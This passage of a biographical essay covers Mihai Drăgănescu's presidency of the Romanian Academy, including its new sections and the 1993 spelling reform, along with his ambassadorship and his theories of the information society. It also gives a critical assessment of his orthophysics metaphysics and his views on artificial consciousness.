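The Academy also posthumously elected people who had never belonged to it. Tecuci names 24, among them the sculptor Constantin Brâncuși, the historian of religions Mircea Eliade, the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth and the composer Béla Bartók, who was born in what is now Romania. The list includes Ștefan Odobleja, a Romanian whose *Psychologie consonantiste* (1938) anticipated parts of cybernetics. Drăgănescu had campaigned for him since 1975 and had edited the book in Romanian. Also on the list is the physiologist Nicolae Paulescu, an early researcher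 on insulin who wrote antisemitic tracts. Tecuci presents all 24 as people denied the recognition they deserved and does not discuss Paulescu's antisemitism.

The Academy gave honorary membership to Romanians outside the country. Tecuci's list, which he says is incomplete, has five from Bessarabia (most of which is now the Republic of Moldova), two from Bukovina and twenty from the diaspora, including the economist Nicolae Georgescu-Roegen, the conductor Sergiu Celibidache and the linguist Eugenio Coseriu. Tecuci also credits Drăgănescu with initiating the election of about fifty of the Academy's members.

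### Institutes, a journal and a new section

The largest practical change was in research. By Tecuci's count, the Academy went from having no institutes in December 1989 to more than fifty under Drăgănescu. The number is plausible because many of these institutes already existed and had belonged to the Academy before Ceaușescu's regime took them away. Tecuci says that Drăgănescu had to defend the institutes against powerful opponents in Romania and abroad, but does not identify them, so it is impossible to judge how serious the threat was or whether the objections had merit.

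Drăgănescu founded the journal *Academica* in October 1990 and wrote its manifesto. He meant it to keep the Academy in touch with educated readers outside its ranks. He directed it until January 1994, and it reached its 350th issue in 2019.

The section for information science and technology was the institution most obviously Drăgănescu's own. The Academy organises its members in sections by discipline, and those who worked on computing belonged to technical sciences. Filip (2021), in *O secție de „Știința şi tehnologia informației“ la Academia Română*, traces the new section through the Academy's annals. In March 1991 Drăgănescu suggested only a subsection. By the assembly of 18–19 December, the proposal had become a change of statute to create two full sections, one for the arts, architecture and audiovisual media and the other for information. Members voted in the hall and then by post,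 and the change passed.

The information section first met in February 1992. It began with six members from the technical sciences, and the Academy added Vasile Mihai Popov, a control theorist living in the United States. One of the six was Victor Toma, who had built Romania's first computer. Filip lists Toma as an honorary member from 1991, but Academia Română dates his election to April 1993.

Filip believes it was the first section of its kind in any European academy. He, Gheorghe Tecuci and Dan Dascălu were founding members, and all three had joined the Academy while Drăgănescu was president.

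### The spelling reform

Drăgănescu's most disputed act as president was the Academy's spelling reform of 1993. One Romanian vowel, roughly the second vowel of "roses" as some English speakers pronounce it, can be written as either *î* or *â*. The Academy's 1932 rules used both letters. A 1953 reform kept only *î*, even in the country's name, which became *Romînia*. In the mid-1960s the authorities allowed *â* again in *România* and related words. The 1993 reform restored *â* inside words generally, kept *î* at the beginning and end, and changed several forms of the verb "to be".

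| Before 1993 | From 1993 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| pîine | pâine | bread |
| mînă | mână | hand |
| cînd | când | when |
| sînt | sunt | I am, they are |
| sîntem | suntem | we are |
| început | început | beginning |
| a coborî | a coborî | to descend |

Drăgănescu first proposed the change in a speech to the Academy on 31 January 1991 and argued for it again on 17 February 1993. He argued on historical grounds that the 1953 rule had been a political order imposed against the national culture, so reversing it was a restoration. The linguist Alexandru Rosetti had asked for the return of *â* shortly before he died, which Drăgănescu treated as a dying request. He named his second speech after Rosetti and three earlier scholars, Hasdeu, Maiorescu and Pușcariu. Tecuci quotes its appeal: "Let us defend our culture, language, and soul."

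Linguists who opposed the change replied that one sound needs one letter. Supporters liked *â* because it made the Latin origin of words visible, as in *pâine* from *panis* and *mână* from *manus*. But the new rule depends on the vowel's position in the word, not its origin, so it also puts *â* in *vânt* ("wind"), from *ventus*, and in *râu* ("river"), from *rivus*, where Latin had no *a*. It also spells the same vowel differently within a single verb, as in *a coborî* and its participle *coborât*. Opponents also regarded *sunt* as a bookish Latinism, since many people said *sînt*.

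These objections are linguistically strong, and the history doesn't answer them, because a government can impose a sensible rule for bad reasons. Drăgănescu's argument does support the claims that Romanians had never had a free say over the 1953 spelling and that their Academy was entitled to reopen the question.

The Academy approved the reform with only one vote against, according to Tecuci. Philology and literature made up one of its fourteen sections, and most of those entitled to vote worked in other fields, so the result is good evidence of what the Academy as a whole wanted but not of what linguists thought. The synod of the Orthodox Church and the ministries of education and culture backed the decision, while critics spoke of "Drăgănescu's orthography".

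The new spelling became the official norm and schools teach it, though some writers and publishers kept the old one for years. AGIR used the old spelling in Drăgănescu's own death notice in 2010. The text has no accents, but it contains *pina* and *ramine*, which can only be the old *pînă* ("until") and *rămîne* ("remains"). The new spellings would have given *pana* and *ramane*.

### After the presidency

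Drăgănescu's presidency ended on 18 January 1994. *Romanian Academy* lists the engineer Virgiliu Constantinescu as his successor, serving until 1998. Both men held the office for about four years, so the change looks like the end of a normal term. There is no record of whether Drăgănescu wanted a second term or stood for one.

From California, Bulucea noticed Drăgănescu gradually disappearing from politics and then heard, with regret, of a tendency to marginalise him in the Academy too. The disappearance from politics did not surprise Bulucea, because he believed that nobody comes out of a revolution a lasting winner, but he found the marginalisation harder to understand. He was repeating what others had told him about it, and he gives no names, dates or reasons. He also mentions that a collaborator whom Drăgănescu had helped a great deal turned against Drăgănescu, and cites Drăgănescu's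 1997 article "Moral parricide", but he does not connect this quarrel with the Academy.

The dates of Drăgănescu's other posts partly support the story that his colleagues sidelined him. He chaired the information section from 1992 to 1994 and again from 1998 until his death, and Dascălu chaired it in between. Drăgănescu also went from president to vice-president of the Academy's committee for the history and philosophy of science and technology in 1994, and became president again in 1998. Both gaps coincide with Constantinescu's term. But Drăgănescu was abroad for the first part of that term, which could by itself explain why he handed over the chair, and in 1997, while Constantinescu was still president, he founded and led a new Academy forum on the information society. If his colleagues did sideline him, they did so only partly and for a few years.

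Drăgănescu was Romania's ambassador to Belgium from 1994 to 1996. Iliescu, who had headed the Council in December 1989, was by then the elected president. The posting may have been a reward or a polite way of moving a former Academy president out of Bucharest, but no available account settles which. His biographers don't describe anything he did as ambassador. Bulucea writes that Drăgănescu recommended the Belgian microelectronics centre IMEC as a model for Romania and invited its founder, Roger Van Overstraeten, to Bucharest. Bulucea doesn't date the invitation, so it may have had nothing to do with the embassy. In 1996 Drăgănescu returned to Romania to take a research post at the Academy's institute for artificial intelligence.

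## What did he argue about information, society and mind?

Drăgănescu wrote about computers and society for most of his career and about philosophy from the late 1970s. His main books on society are *Sistem și civilizație* ("System and civilisation", 1976), *A doua revoluție industrială* ("The second industrial revolution", 1980) and *Informatica și societatea* ("Informatics and society", 1987). According to the Romanian Academy, he first published the ideas in these books in periodicals between 1970 and 1985, when he was also helping to run the computing programme.

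### Computers for every citizen

In studies from 1970, when most Romanians had never seen a computer, Drăgănescu described a society with an "informatics medium". This computing environment would serve individuals, organisations and society as a whole, both in their own work and in their dealings with one another. It was to develop without a detailed plan, like the national informatics system, which Academia Română describes as growing almost biologically.

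Tecuci thinks the internet confirmed this vision. The comparison is fair in that the internet serves individuals and grew without a master plan. But people reached it through cheap personal machines and commercial services, whereas the Romanian programme relied on state computing centres. The general idea was also circulating abroad. American computer scientists had talked since the early 1960s of supplying computing to the public like electricity, and the first nodes of the ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, were running by the end of 1969. Romania's first packet-switching network was UNIREA, a 1982 experiment led by the engineer Marius Guran. Filip credits Drăgănescu with an essential part in starting a national research network ten years later.

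The 1980 book names microelectronics, automation and informatics as the decisive factors in a second industrial revolution. In the late 1970s he had proposed a new national programme along the same lines, but the political leadership rejected it. He later edited volumes on artificial intelligence and robotics (1983), the future of the software industry (1985) and "fifth-generation" computers (1985), then the name for machines meant to reason with stored knowledge.

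Drăgănescu gave his fullest account of society as a user of information in the fourth part of *Ortofizica*, his main philosophical work. Laura Pană, an admirer, summarises it in *Filosofia, ştiinţa şi ingineria conştiinţei la Mihai Drăgănescu* (2012). He treated society as two joined processors, one physical and biological, consisting of people, institutions and their surroundings, and the other consisting of minds and computers. New information circulates in society and can change both processors. Two groups can hold different information about the same event, and they come to share it only if they agree on what it means, including what it means to them as felt experience. He thought such agreement was hard to reach.

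He also distinguished between the information of a creative civilisation, a stagnating society, and a society based on "system" without real civilisation. Pană cites the passage from a 1989 edition, published in the last year of the Ceaușescu regime, but doesn't say whether Drăgănescu had Romania in mind.

### Three stages of society

After 2000 Drăgănescu divided the age of information into three stages: the information society, the knowledge society and the consciousness society. He defined the first as the society based on the internet. He listed three "vectors", or tools, that would carry a country into the second. Two were technical, an advanced internet and electronic books. The third was knowledge management, which covered both the running of organisations and the moral use of knowledge worldwide. According to Academia Română, his own electronic book, *L'universalité ontologique de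 l'information* (1996), was the first Romanian book to appear in full on the internet.

Iancu says that Drăgănescu foresaw the knowledge society as early as 1986. Drăgănescu may have reached the idea on his own, but the management writer Peter Drucker had already titled part of a 1969 book "The Knowledge Society".

Drăgănescu advised Romania to start on the knowledge society while it was still building the information society. He warned that if the country waited to finish the information society first, it would always be late. This advice was sound, and it follows almost directly from his definitions. If an advanced internet is the first step into the knowledge society, a country that improves its network is already working on both stages.

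In *Societatea conștiinței* ("The consciousness society", 2007), Drăgănescu described the third stage, the consciousness society, as the true civilisation towards which conscious beings tend. He wrote that one cannot conceive of such a society without a fundamental consciousness of existence, and that one can only make suppositions about how that consciousness acts. This stage therefore depends on his metaphysics, whereas the first two are forecasts about technology and policy that a reader can accept without it.

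### The argument for orthophysics

He built up orthophysics in *Profunzimile lumii materiale* ("The depths of the material world", 1979), *Ortofizica* (1985) and *Inelul lumii materiale* ("The ring of the material world", 1989). The central argument has four steps:

1. Present-day science describes structure: particles, fields, and the ways in which things are arranged and interact.
2. Structure does not account for felt meaning, such as what it is like to see red or to understand a sentence.
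3. Felt meaning is real and belongs to nature.
4. So nature has an ingredient that present-day science leaves out.

The first step has respected precedents, including Bertrand Russell's argument in 1927 that we learn from physics about the structure of the world but little about what has that structure. For the second step, Drăgănescu relied on the neurobiologist Susan Greenfield in a 1997 talk, which he reprinted as *Constiinta fundamentalã a existentei* (2004). Greenfield called the brain a machine that generates consciousness, but she also observed that a solid object goes on existing when nobody feels it, while consciousness cannot exist unless somebody experiences it. Drăgănescu added that nobody had shown how this subjectivity could come from the structure of neurons and molecules alone.

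He called the missing ingredient informatter. *Neighborhoods in and among Phenomenological Categories* (2002) describes it as a fundamental type of matter with "sensibility", which is both a physical process and a kind of information. He called the individual meanings in informatter orthosenses. He paired informatter with orthoenergy, which in his account supplies the energy for physical things but has no measurable quantity of energy itself. He placed both outside space and time because he thought the notions of space and time lose their meaning below certain very small dimensions, so anything deeper cannot have a place or a date.

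In this theory, a universe begins as a family of orthosenses in informatter. If these couple with orthoenergy, they produce space, particles and physical laws; otherwise, the would-be universe disappears. The laws of physics are therefore secondary, and the deepest laws are meanings, beginning with the orthosense "to exist".

Drăgănescu used the same scheme to distinguish living from non-living things. A stone contains informatter only coupled with orthoenergy, as the information that gives its particles their properties. An organism also contains informatter directly. He called this inward access "intro-openness", and it explains the "ring" in his title, because the deep reality produces matter, matter forms organisms, and organisms open back onto the deep reality.

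In the 1979 book, Drăgănescu also reached the idea of informatter by another route. He reasoned that particles must consist of some deeper matter, and that matter needs information to take a form. According to Pană, Drăgănescu admitted that he was not yet on scientific ground at this stage.

### Does the argument work?

Drăgănescu's argument is weakest where it moves from saying that structural science does not explain felt meaning to saying that it cannot. Nobody has explained felt meaning through structure, but that may be because people don't know enough yet. Chemists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and biologists explained life by a vital force. Both ideas became unnecessary once people understood molecular motion and biochemistry. Drăgănescu saw that present ignorance was not enough to support his claim, and formulated a "principle of insufficiency", according to which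 structural science can never explain life, mind or the deep reality.

Drăgănescu could reasonably use Greenfield's contrast to answer the caloric example. Heat and growth are behaviours of matter, so a description of moving parts can in principle explain them completely. An experience also feels like something, and it is at least unclear how any description of parts could include that. Many philosophers who reject everything else in orthophysics take this problem seriously.

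But the reply supports only his claim about minds. A bacterium feeds, repairs itself and copies its genes, and matter can do all of these things. Claiming that it needs informatter simply because it is alive is much closer to the old idea of a vital force. In *Über Leben*, a thesis unrelated to Drăgănescu, Poledna (2025) attributes the difference between the living and the non-living to how processes are organised, not to a special substance. This view requires fewer assumptions, and Drăgănescu's four steps give no reason to abandon it.

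A physicalist, who thinks a mind consists only of physical processes, can also dispute the second step. Duch, in *Brain-Inspired Conscious Computing Architecture*, argues that a brain-like system able to comment on its own internal states would claim to have felt experiences. If so, structure alone can explain why people say that structure leaves something out. Drăgănescu could answer that this explains the claim but not the feeling. He would then have to say whether informatter changes how neurons behave. If it does, physiologists should eventually find neurons departing from known physics. If it doesn't, people would talk about their feelings in the same way without it.

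Drăgănescu held that every structural physical process is equivalent to a computation, and that any information processing which is not computation must involve felt meaning. He found support in the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system simple if computable models could capture it, and considered organisms complex because they needed models that no computer could run. Drăgănescu also concluded from this that a science of complexity would not explain the mind, because structural complexity usually reduces to a small amount of information that generates it.

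This argument has two weaknesses. First, it is a conjecture that every physical process is equivalent to a computation. Second, even if organisms did something beyond computation, it wouldn't follow that they did it by means of felt meaning. Mathematicians know of problems that no computer program can solve in general, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and these problems are purely structural, with nothing felt about them.

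This is still the part of the theory that comes closest to being testable. A complete computational account of a living creature and its behaviour would count against his claim that life involves more than computation, while a human ability that no computation could reproduce would support it. Nobody has demonstrated such an ability. He also wrote that access to the informatter supporting a universe would make it possible to change physical laws locally. Such a change would be strong evidence for the theory, but the available accounts do not specify where it would happen, how large it would be or what conditions it would require, so failing to find one would not refute the theory.

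Drăgănescu cited one finding from quantum physics, that measurements on two distant particles can show correlations that no local mechanism explains. He took this to show that the deep reality has no distances. But ordinary quantum theory predicts these correlations without informatter.

Drăgănescu's late work avoided conflict with established physics, but this made his theory harder to test. In *Effective Theories And The Phenomenological Information*, Drăgănescu, Roy and Kafatos (2010) hold that structural theories work from the scale of the universe down to the Planck scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and fail only below it or across the whole collection of universes. The body of a neuron is about 10³⁰ times the Planck length, which makes it hard to see how events below that length could affect a thought.

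### Mathematics for felt meaning

From 2000 Drăgănescu tried to express the theory mathematically using category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow leads from A to B and another from B to C, they combine into an arrow from A to C, and each object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. A functor maps one category into another and preserves these combinations. Category theory suited him because a mathematician can often work with the arrows and ignore what the objects are made of.

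He proposed that a mind has a "phenomenological category", whose objects contain felt meanings. Two objects in it are neighbours if an arrow connects them, and two categories are neighbours if a functor acts between them. Distance plays no part, so two thoughts can be neighbours even if the corresponding places in the brain are not close together. He suggested that a person's mind might in this way be a neighbour of other minds, and even of a fundamental consciousness.

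The definitions are clear enough, but the 2002 paper gives no way to tell whether an arrow exists between two given thoughts, and it proves no theorem about phenomenological categories. Drăgănescu himself asked whether category theory would serve only as a language for felt meaning or could become a new branch of mathematics. He left the question open, though in this paper category theory served only as a language.

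### Noica, Kafatos and the question of God

Constantin Noica, the most influential philosopher in Romania in the 1980s, took a close interest in orthophysics. He predicted that it would "deeply amaze and impress the unsuspecting thinkers of the XXI century". In the summer of 1987, at his mountain retreat in Păltiniș, he asked Drăgănescu what the theory implied about the existence of God. Noica died that December. Drăgănescu wrote down some thoughts on the question in 1988 and published them in 1993, but he didn't yet have an answer.

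Drăgănescu gave his reception speech at the Academy, "Philosophical tension and the cosmic sentiment", on 6 September 1990. The literary scholar Zoe Dumitrescu-Bușulenga gave the reply. He later decided that a cosmic sentiment was not enough to explain spirituality.

A meeting in 1995 with the astrophysicist Menas Kafatos, at the Krasnow Institute in Virginia, changed his mind. Kafatos and Robert Nadeau had argued in *The Conscious Universe* (1990) that the universe is an undivided whole which displays its own order "self-reflexively". Since human consciousness is also a self-reflexive awareness of order, they concluded that the universe is in this sense conscious. The argument relies heavily on the word "self-reflexive", because a system can display order without being aware of it. Drăgănescu noticed a similar problem and said that a conscious universe would need some special ingredient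 besides its quantum structure.

In his 1997 talk, Drăgănescu argued that a fundamental consciousness could not sit at some point inside the universe or spread through all of it, so it would have to belong to the deeper reality described by orthophysics. In his theory, the permanent orthosenses there have only an "infra-consciousness", a sensitivity with a definite meaning. But he reasoned that if they can give rise to conscious beings within a universe, they might also form a full consciousness outside every universe. He concluded that this was possible without adding anything to the theory. Tecuci dates this conclusion to 2003, but Drăgănescu himself called 1997 the turning point.

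He later called both the fundamental consciousness and God "very plausible". His argument supports at most the weaker claim that orthophysics allows for such a consciousness, and he conceded that a universe could come into being without one. In 1997 he preferred not to make consciousness a separate basic element, but Pană reports that his 2007 book puts it on the first level of existence, beside orthoenergy and informatter. She asks whether it can then give existence a purpose, since meanings enter only at the second level, and concludes that on a consistent reading of the model it cannot.

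Criticism of this kind is rare, and no review by a philosopher or physicist outside Drăgănescu's circle of sympathisers has been found. Ştefan, in *Profunzimile Existenţei în filosofia secolului XX*, places the theory within a wider twentieth-century effort to integrate knowledge. Manolescu (2015), in *Însemnări despre vocabularul sistemului ontologic drăgănescian*, finds the vocabulary fruitful but warns that its central terms, "phenomenological" and "structural", may cause confusion. Drăgănescu also published much of this work in the Academy's journals, including *Academica*, which he had founded, and *Noema*, which he directed. So Noica's prediction remains praise from a friendly reader, with little sign so far of the amazement he expected.

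### Artificial intelligence and conscious machines

Drăgănescu thought that engineers might one day produce consciousness. In his 1979 book, he had already suggested that a mathematical description of the brain as a machine could be a preliminary step towards it. His classification of information in *Ortofizica* distinguishes between a mind, a computer with artificial intelligence and a computer that only manipulates symbols.

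In December 2001 he gave a paper in Bucharest called "Neural Engineering and Neuroelectronics Facing Artificial Consciousness". His article of the following year cites it only for the technical point that a structure composed only of phenomenological elements is itself phenomenological. According to Pană, he stated his position more fully in *Societatea conștiinței*, where he argued that both natural and artificial consciousness require a further factor, which is still unknown. He rejected the principle that consciousness depends only on the working and growing complexity of familiar things such as brains, computers and neural networks, and thought it had led only to unsuccessful experiments.

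This put him at odds with a common opinion of the time. *Artificial Consciousness* (2001), an article in the IEEE's magazine *Computer*, notes that many people expected consciousness to emerge in complex computing machines. Drăgănescu agreed that artificial consciousness was possible but disagreed about how it could be achieved. His objection to the first principle was weaker than it sounds, because failed experiments with the machines of 2007 could not show what more complex ones would do. He also had little standing to demand results, since his own principle rested on a factor that nobody had identified.

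He distinguished several types of artificial consciousness and discussed conscious quantum computers, which he imagined would coordinate virtual networks. He also thought that artificial consciousnesses might be necessary for the consciousness society, because some human biological characteristics stood in its way. *Artificial versions of intelligence and consciousness, steps toward the society of conscience* (2017) takes up this idea and suggests that a well-guided artificial consciousness could show what natural consciousness would be like without the distortions of genetic inheritance.

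### The institute that bears his name

Drăgănescu did most of this late work while at the Academy's institute for artificial intelligence, which he founded in 1994. He held the highest research grade there from 1996 until his death. The Academy forum he founded in 1997 later became the Forum for the Knowledge Society, and he was its honorary president from 2000. When he became head of the information science section again in 1998, he defined its field to include the philosophy of information as well as telecommunications, software and the internet.

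The institute has been named after him since 2013. It works mainly on natural language processing, machine learning, computer-assisted teaching and models for cognitive engineering, according to Basilica.ro's *Institutul de Cercetări pentru Inteligență Artificială al Academiei Române aniversează* (2024). It has also taken part for more than a decade in European networks that develop language technology.
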